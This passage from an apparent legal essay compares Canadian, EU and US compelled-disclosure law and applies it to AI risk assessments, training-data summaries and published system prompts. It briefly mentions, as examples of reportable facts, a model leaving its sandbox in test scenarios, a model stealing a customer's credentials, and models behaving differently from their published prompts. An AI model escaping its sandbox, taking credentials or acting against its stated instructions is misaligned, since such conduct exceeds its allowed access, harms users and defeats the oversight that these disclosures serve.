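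The government had also argued, as American states do, that its warning stated fact, not opinion. La Forest would have upheld the warnings, but he rejected this argument because the line was "too fine to warrant the distinction" in that context. The distinction has mattered more when Canadian judges consider whether compelling speech is justified. In 1984 the same court set aside a labor board's order that would have made a bank appear to endorse views it might not hold. Five years later, the fact that the letter of recommendation contained only undisputed facts counted in favor of the arbitrator's order.

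### How the EU protects companies

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression in Article 11 and the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16. The freedom to conduct a business has no close equivalent in the American disclosure cases. It includes a company's freedom to use its own money, staff and technology as it chooses, so an expensive reporting duty can limit this freedom regardless of what the company must report.

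Under EU law, any limit on a fundamental right must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, serve a recognized public interest and be proportionate. When a measure involves complex political, economic and social choices, EU judges usually strike it down only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim. This test is much easier for a government to meet than strict scrutiny, and probably easier than the Canadian test, which requires the government to justify its choice with evidence.

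The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, applied this approach to tobacco in *Philip Morris Brands* (2016). A 2014 directive required a text warning and a color photograph covering 65 percent of the front and back of each pack. The tobacco companies called the figure arbitrary and said it left them too little space. The court replied that World Health Organization guidelines recommend warnings on more than half of the pack, and that the companies still had enough space. It also cited the guidelines' conclusion that large pictures provoke a greater emotional response and motivate people to quit. In the United States, judges had treated the emotional force of the first pictorial warnings as a reason against requiring them.

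The judgment is weaker authority on compelled speech than its result suggests, because the English court that referred the case had asked only whether the compulsory warnings were proportionate. The EU court therefore didn't consider whether the warnings limited expression under Article 11. It did consider Article 11 when it reviewed a different rule, which banned promotional claims on packs, even accurate ones. Under that rule, a company can't print a cigarette's tar content, because smokers might conclude that a low figure makes the cigarette safe. The court accepted that the ban limited expression but held that protecting health outweighed the companies' commercial interest.

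### When the risk itself is in dispute

On the same day, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Pillbox 38* (2016), a case about a product whose dangers were much less certain. A maker of electronic cigarettes argued that its products were largely harmless and helped people stop smoking. The EU's institutions replied that the products could cause nicotine addiction and lead non-smokers to tobacco. A World Health Organization report found that the evidence neither confirmed nor ruled out the second effect.

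The directive required manufacturers to notify the authorities six months before selling a new product. The notification had to include information on the nicotine dose that users would absorb under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions, which the court read as the minimum, average and maximum levels normally expected. Each product also had to come with a leaflet that covered possible adverse effects and warnings for particular risk groups.

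The court upheld these duties, relying partly on the precautionary principle, which allows lawmakers to act against a possible health risk before its reality and seriousness are fully apparent. Uncertainty supported the duty to notify the authorities, because they needed data to find out how dangerous the products were. In the glyphosate case, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit treated scientific disagreement as a reason to block California's warning.

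The contrast between the two cases is imperfect. Pillbox accepted that the vapor contained some toxic and carcinogenic substances, though less than tobacco smoke does. It objected to the leaflet mainly because the same information could go on the packaging, rather than because the information was false. It relied on its business and property rights, not on freedom of expression. Still, the EU court gave no indication that it considered a required disclosure suspect because experts disagree about the product.

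### Amazon's risk assessments

The closest EU ruling to a dispute about AI reports concerns the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including illegal content and "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on elections, civic discourse, public health and mental well-being. They must also publish reports on the results, although they can remove confidential information. American courts would probably consider several of these topics political, and the Ninth Circuit blocked a similar duty to assess whether children might see harmful content.

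Amazon challenged the duties after the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated its store as a very large platform. The EU General Court rejected the challenge in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025). The court agreed that the duties limited the freedom to conduct a business, since they could be costly and require complex technical changes, but found them justified. Amazon argued that a shop doesn't threaten elections or public debate, but the court pointed out that users could post political or illegal material in advertisements and reviews, and that Amazon's advertising terms already prohibited political content.

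Amazon also proposed a less intrusive version of its duty to maintain a public database showing who paid for advertisements and whom they targeted. It wanted only researchers and authorities to have access. The EU General Court answered that a less restrictive alternative isn't enough to defeat a law under the freedom to conduct a business. It added that public access would work better because the media and consumer groups could then look for illegal or inappropriate advertising. California might have to prove a similar point about public reports on catastrophic risk, and it would get far less deference under strict scrutiny.

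Amazon used Article 11, which protects freedom of expression, only against a duty to offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling users. It didn't argue that a required risk assessment forces a company to express an opinion, so that argument remains open in the EU. EU courts give freedom of expression the same meaning as the European Convention on Human Rights does. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights, which interprets the convention, declined to rule out a right not to speak but didn't say how far it would extend.

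### What the EU AI Act makes public

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and extra duties on providers of those with systemic risk. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American frontier AI safety laws.

| Duty | Providers covered | Who receives the information |
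|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | All | The public |
| Technical documentation, including test results | All, with an exemption for many open-source models | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information on capabilities and limitations | All, with the same exemption | Companies that build the model into their products |
| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | Models with systemic risk | No general duty to publish; the AI Office can demand documents |
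| Serious-incident reports | Models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Its template for the public summary is much more precise than California's AB 2013. For text, a provider chooses among three size ranges, the largest being more than 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. It must also list the top 10 percent of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content. Small companies can list fewer. xAI has asked whether a developer can name "the Internet" as its source, and in the EU it clearly cannot. But the extra detail might also strengthen a provider's complaint about trade secrets.

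In the EU, developers mostly give their forecasts and judgments to officials rather than publish them. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Providers that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries of these documents only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out sensitive details. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires the largest developers to publish both a framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

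The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

As of early December 2026, no provider appears to have asked the EU courts to strike down these duties for violating fundamental rights. A provider could challenge a decision addressed to it, such as a fine or the designation of its model, and argue that the underlying rule is unlawful, as Amazon did. It could also sue in a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice. After the Amazon ruling, a claim based only on cost would be difficult, since the AI Act also defines systemic risk partly by "reasonably foreseeable negative effects".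 A claim that a risk assessment compels opinion would be newer, but the provider would have to explain why a mostly confidential report to a regulator seriously harms its expression.

### Purpose and burden count for more than content

The Canadian and EU cases depended mainly on what the government was trying to achieve and how much it burdened the company. Canada lost in 1995 because it hadn't shown why it needed anonymous warnings on packs that left companies no room to reply. It won in 2007 with a larger warning that named its author, and with better evidence. The EU won the e-cigarette case even though the risk was uncertain, and the Amazon case even though the required risk assessments called for prediction and judgment.

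Whether a disclosure is a fact or a forecast can still affect parts of a court's analysis. A warning based on weak evidence may do little to protect health, and a company is harmed more when it must appear to believe something it rejects. A Canadian law could well fail if it required the chatbot's developer to announce in its own name, with no chance to respond, that its product might kill thousands of people. A law could instead require the developer to give regulators its own estimate and reasons, and leave it free to call the risk negligible. That requirement would be much more likely to survive in Canada or the EU than the public version would be in the Ninth Circuit.

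## Is the distinction between facts and uncertain risks sound?

Judges in Canada and the EU do without a sharp line between facts and forecasts, and legal scholars disagree about whether American law needs one. Some researchers doubt that disclosing either does much good.

### The case for the line

One argument for the distinction is that an inspector can check a published system prompt, but tiny probabilities are much harder to test. If one expert puts the yearly chance of mass harm at one in a thousand and another at one in a million, about 3,000 harmless years would have to pass before the evidence favored the lower estimate by 20 to 1. An attorney general can't wait that long, so a state that punished bad forecasts would in practice punish the ones its officials found implausible.

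A compelled forecast may also make a company express a view it doesn't hold. In *Compelled Commercial Speech* (2015), the law professor Robert Post argues that this is worse than having to state a fact. The First Amendment protects citizens as speakers when they argue about politics, because a democratic government should respond to public opinion, which should consist of views people are willing to call their own. When a company sells something, the First Amendment mainly protects the audience's interest in information, so the company's reluctance to reveal a fact counts for little. But Post thinks audiences have no similar constitutional interest in a company's opinions, and that forcing a company to voice opinions can distort public debate.

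Post draws partly on a 2001 Supreme Court case in which a mushroom producer objected to supporting the message that mushrooms are worth eating whatever their brand, because it wanted to say its own were better. The Court treated the message as a compelled opinion and ruled for the producer. So although Post favors broad disclosure, he largely accepts the distinction between facts and judgments.

Official wording can also mislead buyers or stigmatize a product that legislators dislike. In *Compelled Commercial Speech and the Consumer "Right to Know"* (2016), Jonathan Adler imagines a law that makes sellers label organic vegetables "Produced with Animal Feces", which could be true but would still stigmatize them. A legislature can also disguise a judgment by defining a loaded phrase in neutral terms. In 1987 the Supreme Court allowed the government to classify three Canadian films about nuclear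 war and acid rain as "political propaganda", partly because the statute defined the phrase neutrally. Post thinks courts should consider how a reasonable reader would understand such words. Otherwise, he writes, a state could make doctors tell patients that abortion is "morally wrong" and define the phrase to mean only that it has measurable risks.

The argument about wording applies mainly to warnings the state writes. A developer that writes its own risk estimate can choose the framing, though it still has to reveal an opinion it might have kept to itself.

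### Can a statement about risk be true?

A statement about evidence can be true even if nobody knows how large the risk is. "The model left its sandbox in 3.1 percent of the scenarios" is either true or false, whatever it implies about the model's behavior elsewhere. "We have not tested whether this chatbot helps untrained people grow a virus" is also either true or false, and it might be more useful to a reader than a test score.

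Even probabilities can be checked if there are enough of them. If a developer gives each of 50 unrelated events a 10 percent chance of happening, about five should happen. If 20 do, the estimates were much too low. A regulator could use this method for common problems, such as outages or users getting around a safeguard, but not for a disaster that may never happen.

Some ordinary contracts also depend on forecasts. The Consumer Leasing Act makes companies explain the terms of longer personal leases, including whether the customer must pay the difference if a car is worth less at the end of the lease than the company expected. Post found no case in which a court had reviewed the act's disclosure rules, even under the lenient *Zauderer* test. He also acknowledges that the law often requires professionals to give opinions. A doctor who keeps a significant finding from a patient can be liable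 for negligence, and the patient usually wants a prognosis as well as the test results. This comparison supports AI disclosure laws only slightly, because a developer hasn't agreed to advise the public the way a doctor has agreed to advise a patient. The comparison is closer when a hospital pays for a model and asks the developer about its dangers.

Defenders of the distinction reply that a true statement can still leave a false or disputed impression, as the Ninth Circuit held when it blocked California's glyphosate warning. Post agrees that a statement's meaning depends on how a reasonable reader would understand it, but warns against confusing its content with people's reaction to it. For example, the public will condemn someone who registers as a sex offender, as the law requires, but the conviction is still a fact.

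Judges usually guess how readers will understand a disclosure, although surveys can test this. Post cites a 2014 study by Daniel Herz-Roiphe, who found that people overwhelmingly considered the phrase "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'" factual. The D.C. Circuit had called it a confession of blood on a company's hands. The vast majority also considered the FDA's pictorial cigarette warnings factual. Someone can call a sentence factual and still read an accusation into it, so the study doesn't prove the court wrong. But it is better evidence than a judge's intuition, and a legislature could run a similar survey before wording an AI disclosure.

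### Choosing which facts to demand

Even a list of plain facts may not be neutral, because a legislature has to choose what goes on it. Adler argues that requiring a label implies that its content ought to matter to shoppers. In 1994 Vermont required labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. The Food and Drug Administration had found that the hormone didn't change the milk's composition and raised no human health concerns. Vermont defended the labels by citing the public's "right to know". In 1996 the Second Circuit blocked them, holding that consumer curiosity alone couldn't justify compelling even an accurate statement.

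Adler shares Judge Kavanaugh's worry that a right to know has no limit. Someone buying a chicken breast might care about antibiotics, the treatment of workers or the farm's carbon emissions. Package space and shoppers' patience are limited, so each required fact leaves less of both for other things the seller could have told them.

If a state required AI developers to report what share of their training text came from conservative websites, the figure would be factual, but the request would look political. A list of the largest sources of every kind would include much of the same information without singling out one side.

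No law can require companies to disclose everything, so lawmakers must choose what to require. Adler would require a substantial government interest, such as protecting people from a harm they don't know about. This would allow a peanut warning but not a label that merely satisfies curiosity. It seems a better safeguard than asking only whether the required statement is a fact, because the Vermont labels would have passed that test.

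The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organization, goes further and objects to compelled disclosure even of facts. It opposed a Washington State bill that would have required a disclosure on AI-generated content. John Coleman, FIRE's legislative counsel, told legislators that compelled speech undermines people's autonomy "whether that speech is an opinion or fact or even just metadata" (data attached to a file). He compared the bill to making a painter reveal whether the model for a picture was a person or a mannequin.

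If FIRE is right, the line between facts and forecasts protects speakers too little, because an order to publish a system prompt would also violate a developer's autonomy. Chen (2022), in *Compelled Speech and the Regulatory State*, observes that hardly anyone disputes the ban on forced ideological statements, but that extending it to truthful facts has caused some of the fiercest disputes. Coleman's comparison is persuasive for a painter but less so for a company describing a product it sells. Washington State requires home sellers to disclose whether the roof has leaked in the past five years and whether the hot tub has known defects. Post uses this example to argue that such a duty has little in common with a forced salute to the flag. In *NIFLA and the Construction of Compelled Speech Doctrine* (2022), he suggests that "compelled speech" may be a confused category if it treats every duty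 to communicate as equally suspect.

FIRE also argues that people who use AI to commit fraud would leave the label off, and that viewers might then trust unlabeled fakes more than before. Similarly, if developers had to publish only the dangers they found, a developer that barely tested its model could look safer than one that tested thoroughly.

### Who makes a fact controversial?

*Zauderer* review covers only "uncontroversial" facts, so an industry may be able to avoid a disclosure by creating enough controversy about it. Haan (2019), in *The Post-Truth First Amendment*, argues that this rule favors "Information Haves", such as corporations, over the consumers, investors and citizens who want their information. Haan calls the rule "paradigmatically post-truth" because it gives information more protection from disclosure when people argue about it.

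Haan also criticizes courts for preferring that the government deliver sensitive information itself. California could have advertised its own abortion services, as the Supreme Court suggested in *NIFLA*, but it can't publicize the results of a developer's private safety tests unless it first gets them from the developer.

Shiffrin (2020), in *Compelled Speech and the Irrelevance of Controversy*, distinguishes seven possible meanings of "uncontroversial" and finds that most protect no credible free-speech interest. Shiffrin writes that many let companies "refuse to acknowledge inconvenient facts". Shiffrin accepts that the wording of a required statement can raise real concerns, but thinks courts can address them without striking down the duty to disclose.

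Post would keep the requirement but read it narrowly, treating information as controversial only if people seriously dispute its truth. In his view, the public may most need facts during a heated political debate. A company could still pay for research that cast doubt on a danger, so a court would have to ask who disputed the claim and how good their evidence was.

People outside industry can also doubt a claimed risk. The Environmental Protection Agency had concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. Independent experts also disagree about catastrophic risk from AI, so a developer that rejects a forecast of catastrophe isn't necessarily creating doubt in bad faith.

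However, developers hold some of the evidence that could narrow this disagreement. If a court blocked disclosure of test results because experts disagreed about the danger, the experts would be less likely to resolve their dispute. Controversy is a good reason not to make a company announce that one side is right, but a much weaker reason to let it withhold the data that both sides are arguing about.

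### Disclosure under uncertainty

Information is often most valuable to people who are unsure what to do. Suppose a business would gain $100,000 by letting an AI agent use its payment system if the agent is reliable, but lose $300,000 if it isn't. If the business thinks the two are equally likely, it will refuse, because it would lose $100,000 on average. If the developer knew whether the agent was reliable and disclosed it, the business could use a reliable agent and refuse an unreliable one. It would then gain $50,000 on average, so the disclosure would be worth $50,000 to it. If the business were already 99 percent sure that the agent was reliable, the same disclosure would be worth only $3,000.

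A rule against compelling information about uncertain dangers could therefore block disclosure where it would help most. Competition might fill the gap, since, as Adler points out, companies have good reason to advertise their products' strengths, and shoppers become suspicious of a company that stays silent while its rivals advertise. But he acknowledges that this may fail when all the products share a weakness. No egg producer, for example, is likely to advertise the cholesterol in eggs. AI developers may also stay quiet about a flaw that all their models share.

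Adler even accepts some disclosure of unproven risks. He thinks a "precautionary" disclosure requirement may be justified if there is scientific evidence that a certain type of risk could be expected. Materials smaller than 100 nanometers, for example, can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance, and scientists don't yet know all the effects on health. A label identifying a suspect particle would be easier to defend than one reading only "contains nanoscale particles". By the same reasoning, a state would do better to require developers to disclose the results of a specific test of a model's knowledge of viruses than to require a general notice that AI may be dangerous.

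The payment example assumes that the developer knows the answer and reports it honestly, which makes disclosure look better than it often is. A developer may be nearly as uncertain as its customers, and it has an obvious reason to sound reassuring. This weakens the case for requiring it to disclose its forecast, but not the case for requiring it to disclose evidence that only it has.

### Does disclosure inform anyone?

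In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) doubt that current laws on training data will achieve much. They compared the purposes of laws such as California's AB 2013 with the information each purpose requires, and drew on earlier research about other disclosure laws.

They found that the required disclosures often don't serve their purpose. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on a particular book needs to be able to search the training data, which AB 2013 doesn't provide for. Someone worried about bias can't judge a model just by whether its dataset is representative, because a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. A developer can correct for skewed data during training, for example by giving more weight to examples from underrepresented groups.

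The cited evidence on nutrition labels concerns their accuracy, not whether shoppers understood them or ate better because of them. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later gave up trying to verify labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. This record weakens the argument from proof, because being able to check a fact does little good if nobody checks it.

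AI disclosures may be harder to check than disclosures about vitamins. Shen and colleagues explain that an outsider who can only ask a model questions usually can't verify what its developer says about the training data. The developer also has an incentive to be vague, because the penalty under California's unfair competition law is at most $2,500 per violation, while admitting to using copyrighted books could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit.

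Even accurate information can fail to help people. Home buyers in the United States may face 50 disclosure forms for a federal home loan, which Shen and colleagues say overwhelm them without stopping predatory lending. After companies had to disclose sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because a company risks less by reporting too much sesame than too little. People with sesame allergies have fewer foods to choose from as a result. Proposition 65 gives sellers a similar reason to warn about safe products.

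The emissions studies that the court credited in *Sanchez* suggest that disclosure can still change companies' behavior even if few customers read it. Companies' emissions are easy to compare because a ton of carbon dioxide is the same unit in every report. AB 2013 sets no standard format for its summaries, so they are much harder to compare. Shen and colleagues recommend a common format and disclosures that journalists, researchers and nonprofits can interpret for everyone else. That seems more realistic than expecting ordinary users to study a model's training data.

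### Why a published prompt may predict behavior poorly

A system prompt is one of the easiest disclosures to verify, but readers may learn less from it than they expect. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh explain in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (2026) that a prompt shows what a developer intends, but an instruction's effect can depend on its phrasing, the length of the input and the model. When xAI corrected Grok and OpenAI tried to make GPT-4o less flattering, both models needed adjustments beyond a changed prompt. A developer could also publish a reassuring prompt but train the model to behave differently. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on prompts, warns that their effects often don't carry over from one model or subject to another, so a successful audit in one setting may mean little elsewhere.

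*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports a randomized trial of an AI agent that guided people through exercises about their goals. The agent challenged participants as often in a study whose prompt didn't ask it to as in one whose prompt did, and none of the instructions about its manner changed its behavior. It did follow instructions that an observer could check in its answers, such as getting the participant to settle on one goal. This pressure to decide was the only behavior that the researchers linked to harm.

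Someone who read that prompt in advance might have wrongly expected more challenging conversations, but could also have noticed the instruction to push people toward a decision. Publishing prompts therefore makes more sense as a way to expose deliberate steering than to prove that a chatbot is safe. For example, a reader learns more from an instruction never to mention a competitor than from an instruction to "be truthful".

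*AISPA* (2026) proposes that independent auditors review prompts in confidence before companies release their products, looking for problems such as manipulation and conflicts of interest. This would keep security details secret, but the public would have to rely on an auditor's judgment instead of reading the prompts. An auditor who read only the prompt would also have the same trouble predicting the system's behavior. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh recommend testing the system's outputs and repeating the tests whenever the prompt changes.

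### Are the easiest duties to defend the least informative?

The public disclosures least open to legal challenge are often the least revealing. In SB 53, these are the basic facts about a model. The summaries of catastrophic risk could reveal the most if they are candid, but they are also the most open to challenge.

There are important exceptions, though. A report that a model stole a customer's credentials is factual, and prospective users would want to know about it. A test result with a clear description of the method can also be more informative than a judgment. If a company's lawyers have reduced its risk assessment to "we consider the risk acceptable", readers would learn more from the test scores.

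But a fact that clearly indicates danger also works as a warning. If nobody knows what the chatbot's score of 62 on the virus questions means, publishing it will alarm few people. If researchers later find that models scoring above 60 give real help to people trying to make weapons, the score becomes far more useful, but the company can also argue more strongly that publishing it makes customers think the product is dangerous.

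How courts respond to that argument may matter more than where they draw the line between fact and forecast. In a 2012 tobacco case that Post quotes, the Sixth Circuit wrote that facts can "disconcert, displease, provoke an emotional response, spark controversy" without becoming opinions. A court that followed this reasoning would let a state compel disclosure of the score even after people understood how alarming it was. A court that looked at the overall message, as the Ninth Circuit did with glyphosate, might block the requirement if experts still disagreed about the danger. Under that second approach, developers would find it easiest to resist disclosing a result just when the public could begin to learn something about the risk from it.
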